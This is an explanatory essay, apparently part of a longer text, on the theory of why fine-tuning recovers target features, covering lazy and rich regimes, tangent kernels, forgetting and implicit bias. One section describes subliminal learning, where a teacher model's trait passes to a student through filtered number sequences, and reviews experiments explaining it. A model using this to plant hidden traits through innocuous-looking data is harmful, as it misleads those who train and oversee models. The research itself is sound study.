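# Why fine-tuning can recover a target feature from a pretrained model

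## What it means to recover a feature from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network on a new task, usually with a fairly small set of examples. It starts from the weights learned in pretraining, a long training run on a broad collection of text, images or other data. Engineers use it to turn a general image classifier into a specialised one, or to make a language model follow instructions. Fine-tuning often needs far fewer examples than training from scratch and often leaves the weights close to their pretrained values.

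Theorists can so far explain only part of why fine-tuning works. One family of explanations supposes that the correct output on the new task depends on a particular feature of the input, and that starting from pretrained weights helps the training algorithm find that feature. Testing this idea requires a definition of a feature and a way to tell whether training has found it.

### Networks, features and overlap

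The smallest network in which the idea makes sense has two layers. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x).

Each term is a neuron. The inner product wᵢ·x measures how far the input extends in the direction of the neuron's weights wᵢ, and the activation function σ applies a nonlinear transformation to the result. A common choice of σ, the ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a₁ to aₖ form the output layer, or head, which takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Large networks also end in a linear output layer but have many more layers before it.

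Training lowers a loss, here usually the average squared difference between f(x) and the correct answer y. Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights by a small step to reduce it, and repeats. Because it uses only local information, the final weights can depend on the starting weights. Pretraining affects fine-tuning by supplying those starting weights.

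In most of this literature, a feature is a direction, either in the space of inputs or, in a deeper network, in the space of activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. The target feature is the direction on which the new task's correct output depends. An inherited feature is a direction that the network already represents because of pretraining. In the simplest case, the target is a single-index model, y = g(u·x), where u is one hidden direction and g is some function of a single number. A multi-index model uses several directions, and *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes feature learning in such models as estimating the subspace that these directions span. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the idea that real networks store everything they use as directions as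 a working assumption of interpretability research, and a formal definition of "feature" as one of the field's open problems.

Overlap measures how close a neuron has come to the target. It is the inner product of two unit vectors, usually the neuron's rescaled weights and the target feature. An overlap of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with any fixed target, so with 10,000 input coordinates a random start gives roughly 0.01. Recovery means reaching an overlap close to 1. In sparse models, where only a few input coordinates matter, it means finding exactly those coordinates.

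Checking whether a network has recovered a feature requires knowing the true feature, which natural data do not provide. Theorists therefore use a teacher-student model, in which a known network (the teacher) generates the labels and a second network (the student) trains on them. They can then compare the directions the student learned with the teacher's.

The sample complexity of recovery is how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension d and with other quantities such as the number of neurons. Constants aside, a method of order d needs about a thousand examples at d = 1,000, and a method of order d² needs a million. A single direction has about d unknown numbers, and Bruna and Hsu give order d as the number of examples that suffices in principle for a fixed accuracy. But the procedure behind that figure compares candidate directions across the whole space, which takes far too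 long in high dimension. Gradient descent from a random start can need many more examples, depending on the target's information exponent, the lowest order at which the target correlates with its hidden direction.

### Fitting the data without finding the feature

A student network can fit its training labels without recovering the teacher's directions. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, using a teacher with three ReLU neurons and inputs with two coordinates so that they could plot the path of every student neuron. When the student started from small random weights, its neurons aligned with the teacher's three directions. When it started from large ones, its neurons hardly moved, but the training loss still fell almost to zero. With 100 input coordinates, students that started from larger weights made larger errors on new examples.

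The second kind of training belongs to the lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The first belongs to the feature-learning, or rich, regime, in which the network's internal features change. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to elastic deformation, in which a small force stretches a material without changing its atomic structure, and feature learning to plastic deformation, in which a larger force rearranges that structure.

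Training can fall anywhere on a continuous scale between lazy and rich. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that requiring a wide network to train stably and usefully leaves only one degree of freedom, which is how much its hidden representations change. The scale is coarse, however, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that quite different ways of learning features all count as "rich". The distinction matters for fine-tuning because lazy training can only recombine what the starting weights already make available.

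### Where the target feature starts

Suppose a base model, the pretrained network before fine-tuning, already responds to stripes, and the new task is to tell zebras from horses. The model already represents the target feature, so only that feature's weight in the output needs to change. Linear probing, which trains the output layer and leaves all other weights fixed, is enough. In the two-layer network above, this means learning k weights, one per neuron, while training the whole network would mean learning more than k times d.

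Pretraining may instead have narrowed down the possible features without identifying the target. The standard example is a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own small set of weights, and the product of those weights gives the coordinate's coefficient. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a pretraining task that uses a random subset of the coordinates, a tenth of them in most of its calculations, and a fine-tuning task that uses some coordinates from that subset and some from outside it. If ten of 1,000 coordinates matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Knowing that all ten are among the 100 that pretraining used would reduce this to about 1.7 × 10¹³.

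Many candidates remain, and the information helps only if gradient descent uses it. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that pretraining changes which solution the algorithm favours through the inherited signed support, which is the set of coordinates with non-zero coefficients and their signs. The narrowed set of candidates can also be continuous. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) studies a single-index target and an inherited direction partly aligned with it. If their overlap were 0.5, the target would have to lie on a cone at 60 degrees around the inherited direction, and fine-tuning would have to find where on the cone it lies.

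Recovery is hardest when pretraining has learned no part of the target feature. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a teacher with m + 1 neurons and a base model that contains exact copies of m of them, plus a spare neuron with tiny length and a random direction. In *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, Dayi and Chen (2024) make the target direction orthogonal to every inherited feature. Linear probing cannot solve such a task with any number of examples, because no reweighting of the inherited neurons produces the missing one. The hidden weights have to change, which risks feature distortion, a change to inherited features that makes them less useful elsewhere.

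Pretraining can help even when the target feature is absent from the pretrained model, because the inherited features account for the rest of the label and the data then have to determine only one new direction. Boursier and Flammarion prove that order d examples suffice in their setting, whereas learning all m + 1 directions from scratch takes at least order md.

We can assume a starting position when proving a theorem, but we don't know beforehand which of the three applies to a trained network, and a single task may well mix all three.

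### Three meanings of a small change

People often describe fine-tuning as a small change to the weights, but they do not always mean the same thing by "small". The change may be small in norm, meaning that its entries are small compared with the weights. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The change may instead have low rank, meaning that its rows are all combinations of the same few vectors. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) ensures this by writing each weight change as a product of two thin matrices and training only those. "Small" may also describe the difference between the old task and the new one, for instance the number of coordinates or neurons that the new teacher adds.

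A hidden layer with two neurons and two inputs is enough to separate norm from rank. Let W hold its weights, one neuron per row, and let Δ be the change:

```
W = | 1  0 |     Δ = | 6  8 |     W + Δ = | 7  8 |
    | 0  1 |         | 6  8 |             | 6  9 |
```

Both rows of Δ are the same, so its rank is one. Its Frobenius norm is √200, about 14.1, which is ten times that of W. Δ also turns both neurons most of the way toward the direction (0.6, 0.8), raising their overlaps with it from 0.6 and 0.8 to above 0.99. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of W instead would be a full-rank change with a hundredth of the norm of W, and it would turn neither neuron.

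Dayi and Chen use the same distinction. Their teacher differs from the base model by Δ = ξcuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along which the neurons shift, the unit vector c sets each neuron's share of the shift, and the number ξ sets its overall size. The k inherited features have length 1, so the base weight matrix has norm √k. One of their theorems covers a ξ proportional to √k, which makes the rank-one change comparable in norm to the whole base matrix. As ξ shrinks towards zero, the same model enters the lazy regime. Low rank alone therefore does not determine which regime fine-tuning is in.

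The absolute norm of the weight change can also be misleading, because what matters for recovery is how far a neuron moves relative to its own length. In the idealised training that Boursier and Flammarion analyse, each hidden neuron keeps its length, so a spare neuron of length α can move by at most 2α. If α is tiny, the hidden weights barely change, even though the neuron turns from a random direction to the target. Its output weight grows to about 1/α to compensate for its small length.

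### The question in one line

θ0 denotes all the weights of the base model, and θ0 + Δ denotes the weights after fine-tuning. The question is under which conditions on θ0, the data and the algorithm Δ points to the target feature, how many examples this takes, and how much it harms other features.

The conditions on θ0 include the target's starting position, its initial overlap with the inherited features, and the size of the weights in each layer. The conditions on the data concern the input distribution, the correctness of the labels, and the number of examples. The algorithm determines which weights can change, how fast they change, and whether Δ must have low rank. A low training loss is not enough to establish any of this, as the experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows. A high overlap with the target also does not show what has happened to the other features.

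### Why theorists use Gaussian inputs and small networks

No one can yet calculate the answer for a large language model, so researchers usually study models small enough to solve. Simon and colleagues defend this practice by comparing it to how physicists use the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom to build intuition about much more complex systems. *The Generative Leap* (2025) calls multi-index models with Gaussian inputs arguably the simplest instance of linear feature learning.

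Gaussian inputs help because they look the same from every direction. Take a student neuron with unit weights w and a teacher neuron with unit weights u. The numbers w·x and u·x are then two Gaussian variables whose correlation is exactly the overlap m = w·u. Nothing else about w and u affects their joint distribution, so the average squared gap between the two neurons depends on m alone. For ReLU neurons it equals

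1 − (1/π)[√(1 − m²) + (π − arccos m)m],

which is about 0.68 at m = 0, about 0.39 at m = 0.5, and zero at m = 1. A training run over thousands of weights reduces to the motion of one number along a curve, and one can ask how long that number takes to climb from 1/√d to nearly 1.

Natural images and text have no such symmetry, and Bruna and Hsu call the Gaussian assumption a critical drawback of methods that rely on it. But they report that spherical symmetry is enough for the basic picture, and that distributions sufficiently close to Gaussian also work when the information exponent is at most two.

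Most of the theorems also simplify the network to one or two layers, without the attention layers of a language model. Dayi and Chen fix c at a random guess and train only u, and Boursier and Flammarion let the output layer adjust infinitely faster than the hidden one. Models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights each capture part of the behaviour, but Simon and colleagues see no unified framework for them yet. *Position* (2026), an essay on the place of ideas in machine-learning research, criticises theory for often relying on stylised models and limits that differ from frontier systems. It recommends treating theory as partial and probing trained models directly.

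A proof in a two-layer network shows that a mechanism can operate and gives sufficient conditions for it. The exact exponents seem much less trustworthy in other settings, and applying any of these results to language models is extrapolation. Some of the theorists have started to test how widely their results apply. Boursier and Flammarion repeated their simulations with a network that had actually been pretrained, rather than one given perfect features by hand, and saw similar dynamics. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet, a standard deep image network, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection and fine-tuned it on the remaining two. The starting scales that matter in their diagonal model also affected accuracy on new images, broadly in the predicted direction, although the experiment could not control how many features the two tasks shared.

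## Small weight changes: fine-tuning as regression with a fixed kernel

Fine-tuning has a nearly complete solution only in the lazy training regime, where the network behaves like a linear model and training reduces to linear regression. The solution gives the size of the weight change a new task requires, how long training takes, and the side effects on old inputs.

### The linear approximation

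Let f(x; θ) be the output, for simplicity a single number, of a network with weights θ. Its gradient ∇f(x; θ0) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the output on x changes when that weight changes. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small Δ, then to first order

f(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·Δ.

The right-hand side is linear in Δ, though usually not in x. Fitting it is a regression in which the gradient is a very long vector of input features and Δ holds the coefficients. The base model determines these features, and they stay fixed throughout training.

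In the two-layer network described earlier, the gradient entry for the output weight aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), the output of neuron i. The entries for wᵢ are aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x. For a ReLU neuron, these equal aᵢx when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. Linear probing can use only the output-layer entries. Training all the weights adds the hidden-layer entries, so a linearised network can fit functions that probing cannot, even though its hidden weight vectors barely change direction.

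The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0).

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on the other. A gradient step that raises the output on x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ0), so the output on x changes in proportion to K(x, x′). If a base model responds to stripes, two photographs of zebras probably have similar gradients, so training on one also changes the output on the other.

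### How far and how fast the weights move

For n training examples, let J be the matrix whose rows are their gradients, so that K = JJᵀ is the n × n matrix of kernel values. Let r = y − f0(X) be the residual, the correct answers minus the base model's outputs. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the sum of squared errors moves the weights along Jᵀr, which changes the residual at the rate −Kr.

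Since K is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors. Each is a pattern of errors across the training set, such as "too low on every zebra and too high on every horse". Multiplying this pattern by K only rescales it by its eigenvalue λ, so the part of the error that follows it shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the other parts. That part falls to about 37% of its starting value in time 1/λ, which is called its time constant.

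If all the eigenvalues are positive, training ends by fitting every label, with Δ = JᵀK⁻¹r. Of all the weight changes that fit the labels in the linear approximation, this one has the smallest norm. The output on any other input x changes by

k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f0(X)),

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The squared norm of the weight change is

‖Δ‖² = rᵀK⁻¹JJᵀK⁻¹r = rᵀK⁻¹r.

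This equals the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ over all the patterns, where cᵢ is the amount of error along pattern i. Take two patterns with one unit of error along each:

| | Eigenvalue 10 | Eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 0.1 | 10 |
| Error left at time 1 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |
| Squared weight change | 0.1 | 10 |

The two errors are equally large, but removing the second takes a hundred times as long and a squared weight change a hundred times as big. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how sensitive the base model's outputs are to its weights along that pattern. For an error of a given size, the weight change is small exactly when the error lies along patterns to which the base model is already sensitive. On this account, fine-tuning is fast and changes the weights little because pretraining has made the model sensitive to the right patterns. Stopping training at time 1 would fit the first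 pattern and leave 90% of the second, which helps if the second is label noise but hurts if it is the target feature.

Algebra cannot tell us which patterns a real pretrained model is sensitive to, or whether its training stays lazy at all.

### A test on fourteen language tasks

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) measured both on RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in missing words and has roughly a hundred million weights. They used 14 classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting questions by type (TREC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). For each task they drew five small training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with regression on the base model's kernel.

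They also checked the two assumptions behind the formulas. The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. For the features to count as fixed, the kernel after training had to stay within a set distance of the kernel before it.

On 12 of the 14 tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance, and on 8 of those, fine-tuning also behaved as the kernel theory requires. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel scored 89.2% on SST-2, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. It scored 77.8% against 93.2% on TREC, and 65.5% against 77.3% on SNLI.

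How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers had turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question, for instance by adding "It was" and a blank after a film review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". When they left out the prompt and attached a new output layer instead, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points.

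Malladi and colleagues support this with a theorem about networks in the infinite-width limit. The theorem assumes that, in this limit, the pretrained model would already solve the task if given a suitable prompt. The residual then starts close to zero, so fine-tuning (including LoRA of high enough rank) stays lazy. A model with a new, randomly initialized output layer cannot meet this assumption because its initial answers are random.

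The theorem also suggests that the prompts may explain the failures. The prompt for TREC was only a colon. For SNLI and the similar task MNLI, inserting the word "Maybe" between two sentences often produced ungrammatical text. But this explanation doesn't fit every case. The base model was already much better than chance on SNLI and MNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on two other sentence-pair tasks, QNLI and RTE, which the kernel could often solve. On the news-classification task AG News, the kernel did well but fine-tuning was not lazy, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

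These tests were lenient. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and an approximation could pass while missing half of the improvement. Dayi and Chen object that the kernel approximation is mainly relevant with only a few dozen examples, and that fine-tuning on many examples achieves far more. The experiment is good evidence that lazy fine-tuning happens in a real language model, at least with little data and a task phrased like the pretraining task, but it is weak evidence about how today's much larger models learn from large fine-tuning sets.

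### Forgetting as kernel overlap

The formula for the output on a new input also holds for an input from an old task. If x is such an input, fine-tuning on the new task changes the model's output on x by k(x, X)K⁻¹r.

Suppose a model has two weights and we fine-tune it on one example. Let the gradient at the training input be (1, 0) and the residual be 1. Then the kernel is K = 1 and the weight change is Δ = (1, 0). An old input with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a kernel value of 0.6 with the training input, so its output changes by 0.6. The output for an old input with gradient (0, 1) does not change.

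The damage also depends on how sensitive the training output is to the weights. If the training gradient were (2, 0), a weight change of (0.5, 0) would be enough to fit the label, and the old output would move by only 0.3. A task that the base model can learn with a small weight change therefore tends to do less damage, other things being equal. But if its gradients overlap strongly with those of an old task, it can still do more damage than a task that needs a large weight change but has no overlap.

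Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use this formula to study which old outputs change. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of old abilities during new training. They credit a closely related expression to Doan and colleagues (2021), who used it mainly to bound the total amount of forgetting. Hidekel and Raviv instead collect the changes in all old outputs into one vector and split it along the eigenvectors of the old task's kernel.

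They tested the formula on Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, which divide standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs into five tasks that a network learns in turn. The predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. In two large image models where only the output layer could change, the similarity was within a few millionths of 1. This result mostly confirms the arithmetic, because a network is exactly linear in the weights of its output layer.

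Between one and six eigenvectors accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting, measured by squared size. To test whether this was only because the kernel has few large eigenvalues, Hidekel and Raviv kept the kernels and replaced the new task's residual with a random one of the same norm. In a space of 500 output directions, the real forgetting had 78% of its squared size in a single direction. Its effective number of directions was 1.6, compared with 123 for the random residual. So the forgetting is concentrated in a few directions because of how the new task's errors line up with the old task.

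Elastic weight consolidation, a standard protection against forgetting, pulls each weight back towards its old value in proportion to its estimated importance for the old task. In one test it roughly halved the change in the old outputs but did not alter the direction of that change. After all five digit tasks, a network with this protection classified 19.8% of the digits correctly, against 19.7% without it. Penalising only the changes along the vulnerable eigenvectors raised accuracy to 77.9%, and an older method that holds all the old outputs in place reached 80.3%.

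All the tasks in these experiments shared one output layer. When each task had its own output layer, elastic weight consolidation worked well, and on the photographs it did slightly better than the new penalty. The vulnerable directions also drifted during training, by 26 degrees on average over four further digit tasks and by 34 degrees on the photographs. The total size of the kernel overlap predicted which pairs of digit tasks would interfere most (a rank correlation of 0.88), but it did much worse for photograph tasks (0.36). Hidekel and Raviv say that the formula captures only part of what happens when all the layers of a deep network change, and that the loss used for language models breaks its assumptions.

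*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) bounds forgetting in two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, trained in the lazy regime on a sequence of tasks whose class centres are mutually perpendicular. The bound grows with the length of training and the number of tasks, and shrinks with the number of examples and neurons. It also implies that penalising the distance from the previous weights gives no protection in this regime, because the penalty is equivalent to changing the step size.

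To make forgetting vanish, though, the theorem asks for a number of neurons of order d⁸. Even with ten input coordinates that would be about a hundred million neurons. The result of Taheri and colleagues proves that plain gradient descent can learn a sequence of tasks without forgetting, but I wouldn't

 use it to choose the width of a real one.

### Subliminal learning

The tangent kernel also helps explain how one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher model that has been instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a student model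 on the rest. The student never receives the instruction but often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, and the linear approximation makes the argument short. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ0. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L, which changes its weights by Δ_T. Now take any set of inputs, related to L or not, and let J hold their gradients at θ0. On these inputs the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, and therefore

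Δ_S·Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student cannot move away from the teacher. Since Δ_T points down the slope of L, the student's step also lowers L to first order, as long as the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs have changed at all.

The gradients from the forgetting example show how much of a trait can pass from teacher to student. Suppose the teacher has learned a trait on an input with gradient (0.6, 0.8), so that Δ_T = (0.6, 0.8) and its output there has risen by 1. The student trains only on an unrelated input with gradient (1, 0), where the teacher's output has risen by 0.6. Matching that output takes Δ_S = (0.6, 0), which raises the student's output on the trait input by 0.36. Training on a second unrelated input with gradient (0, 1) would add the remaining 0.64.

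The theorem requires identical starting weights, because otherwise the gap between the two models' outputs reflects more than what the teacher has just learned. It also covers only one small step for each model. The number experiment also falls outside the theorem because the student trains on filtered samples of text rather than the teacher's numerical outputs, and because a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction has not changed its weights.

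#### Tests in small networks

Small image classifiers come closer to the theorem's assumptions. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that the task did not use. They then trained a student to match only those extra outputs on random noise. The student classified 75% of real digits correctly if it had started from the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5%, about chance, if it had not. It also stayed near chance when training could change only the layer that produced the extra outputs, so the transfer depended on changing the layers that both sets of outputs share.

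Li and colleagues extend the one-step argument to many steps by assuming that interference from other training examples averages out. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured gradient alignment during training in 100 runs of a similar experiment. The gradient for matching the teacher's extra outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But their inner product was positive on 78% of the steps, and the students ended at 55% accuracy on average. This weak alignment causes the transfer in this network. When the researchers removed the matching gradient's component along the digit gradient at every step where it helped classification, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

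A student can recover only the part of Δ_T that affects the outputs it trains on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write this visible part as Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ_T, where λ is here a small constant that stabilises the inverse. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals and had students imitate only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. For convolutional networks, the visible fraction of the trait and the transfer were both close to zero. For a narrow plain network, the fraction was about 0.11, yet the student picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion. The formula therefore ranked the networks correctly but underestimated the amount of transfer. Zhang and Chen also found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point, as expected of a local approximation.

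#### The dispute over language models

The effect can be strong in language models. Li and colleagues repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and the share of "cat" answers rose from 3% to 91%. The trait can also be an ability. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher skilled at counting letters gained 32.5 percentage points in letter counting to reach 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained nothing, although it could easily learn the task from direct training.

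It is much less clear whether the theorem explains these results. Nief and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they increased the rank of LoRA, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its fine-tuning but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. This dependence fits the kernel picture, since inputs that share text should have more similar gradients. But the theorem doesn't require a low-rank weight change, so the loss of transfer under full fine-tuning doesn't fit.

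*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) corrected that finding. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was far too low for the smallest ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student answered "cat" 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

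Penalties on the size of the weight change also strengthened transfer, which the fixed-kernel account does not easily explain. In linear regression, such a penalty shrinks every component of the solution, so it could increase the trait only by suppressing components that had worked against it. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that the trait is a simple way to fit the teacher's data, and that regularisation favours simple solutions over memorising individual examples, though they have not yet tested this directly.

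A different challenge concerns the shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a family of small open language models that exist in several versions with different random initial weights and different orders of the pretraining data. They counted how often a student ended with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had:

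| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the pairs in the top row satisfy the theorem's condition, which concerns the weights at the start of fine-tuning, not the random weights before pretraining. The theorem would lead us to expect their much larger gains. But the other rows show that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. When the students instead learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

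Some of the transfer has a simpler cause, which is how often each number appears in the teacher's sequences. Tang and colleagues replaced those sequences with random ones that had about the same number frequencies. These still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5–36% in another model family, OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also proposes that the student learns to add a fixed direction to its activations that imitates the effect of the teacher's instruction. Traits that the researchers could not induce by adding such a direction by hand did not transfer either. This explanation need not contradict the kernel argument, which is about how the weights move, not what they come to compute. But shared gradients are probably only one of several ways a trait can pass between language models.

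### What a fixed kernel cannot explain

All these formulas use the gradients at θ0 and assume that the neurons barely change direction. A network that these formulas describe can fit the new task without recovering the target feature, like the lazy students in the experiment by Chizat and colleagues.

The fixed-kernel formulas can also greatly overestimate the time and weight change needed to learn something new. Suppose a network has only two weights, f(x) = awx, both starting at 0.01, and is trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. The gradient is (0.01, 0.01), so K = 0.0002. The formulas give a time constant of 5,000 and a squared weight change of about 5,000.

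Real gradient descent gets within 1% of the label by about time 7, with a squared weight change of about 2. As either a or w grows, the output becomes more sensitive to the other. The base model is almost insensitive to the new task, but training increases the kernel to about ten thousand times its starting value.

Similarly, the tiny spare neuron in Boursier and Flammarion's base model contributes almost nothing to the kernel at θ0, yet it ends up representing the missing feature. Dayi and Chen also prove that gradient descent can find the target direction when the weight change is as large as the base weights and the linear approximation no longer holds.

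## How the starting weights make inherited features cheap to reuse

The two-weight network f(x) = awx, for which the fixed-kernel formulas went wrong, is the smallest diagonal linear network. A larger one gives each input coordinate i its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and computes

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ.

The model is an ordinary linear regression on x with coefficients β. But training adjusts u and v rather than β itself, and a coefficient changes faster when its two weights are large. Pretraining leaves some weights large and others tiny, so fine-tuning tends to fit new data using the coordinates that pretraining used. The model is simple enough for theorists to calculate how strong this tendency is and how many examples it saves.

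### Why gradient flow minimises a penalty

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At each moment the training errors push every coefficient up or down. The push on coordinate i is the sum, over the examples, of the current error times xᵢ. Gradient flow changes uᵢ at the rate vᵢ × push and vᵢ at the rate uᵢ × push, so the coefficient changes at the rate

(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) × push.

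The squares uᵢ² and vᵢ² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. Call this difference 2μ. Then uᵢ² + vᵢ² equals 2√(βᵢ² + μ²), and integrating over the whole of training gives

½ arcsinh(βᵢ/μ) at the end − ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/μ) at the start = total push on coordinate i.

The function arcsinh is nearly a straight line close to zero and grows like a logarithm further out.

With fewer examples than coordinates, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data. The equation determines one of them, because the total pushes on all d coordinates depend on only n numbers, the accumulated error on each example. The same equation is the condition for minimizing a certain penalty among the vectors that fit. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) set out this argument in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* and extended it to layers that start at different sizes. If training starts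 from β = 0, the penalty depends only on the final coefficients. From any other start, it measures a kind of distance from the starting coefficients, called a Bregman divergence. Nobody adds this penalty to the loss, so theorists call the preference for vectors that minimize it an implicit bias.

Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with y = 2, and both coefficients start at zero. If μ is large, arcsinh stays in its nearly linear range and training ends near β = (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If μ = 0.01, training ends near (0.97, 0.07). As μ shrinks further, the result approaches the sparse solution (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values.

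Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that this happens in general. In the lazy limit, where the starting weights are large, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, while small starting weights lead it to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If only s of d coordinates matter, minimizing the sum of absolute values takes about s log d examples, and minimizing the sum of squares takes about d. With 50 relevant coordinates out of 10,000, that is about 460 examples against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. However, their guarantee for the sparse limit requires exponentially small starting weights, which may be impractical.

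### The price of an old and a new coordinate

After pretraining, both the weights and the penalty vary across coordinates. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) derived this penalty in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* for pretraining that starts from vanishingly small weights. Anguita and colleagues extended the result to starting weights of any size.

In both cases each coordinate has two pairs of weights, and its coefficient is the product of one pair minus the product of the other. A coefficient can therefore start at zero even when its weights are nonzero. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the network by setting both of a coordinate's first-layer weights to their sum and both of its output weights to the same number γ. This returns every coefficient to zero, and only the first-layer weights still carry information from pretraining.

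Let p be the speed at which a coefficient first responds to a push after this reset. Its contribution to the penalty is

q = (p/4)(1 − √(1 + z²) + z arcsinh z), where z = 2β/p.

When β is small compared with p, this is close to β²/(2p). When β is much larger than p, it grows almost in proportion to the size of β. With γ = 0, Anguita and colleagues' formula for the speed becomes

p = 2c(1 + b)(1 + √(1 + (β′/c)²)),

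where β′ is the coefficient that pretraining learned. The overall scale c is the sum of the squares of a coordinate's first-layer and output weights before pretraining. The relative scale b is the difference between those squares divided by c, so it runs from −1, where only the output layer starts away from zero, to 1, where only the first layer does.

In most of their calculations c is 0.001, and pretraining gives a tenth of the coordinates coefficients of ±3.16. At b = 0, an inherited coordinate then has p ≈ 6.3 and an unused one has p = 0.004. The formula gives these prices:

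| Relative scale b | Price of an inherited coefficient of 1 | Price of a new coefficient of 1 | Effect of doubling the inherited coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 2.6 | price × 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.078 | 3.0 | price × 3.9 |
| −0.99 | 1.6 | 5.3 | price × 2.4 |

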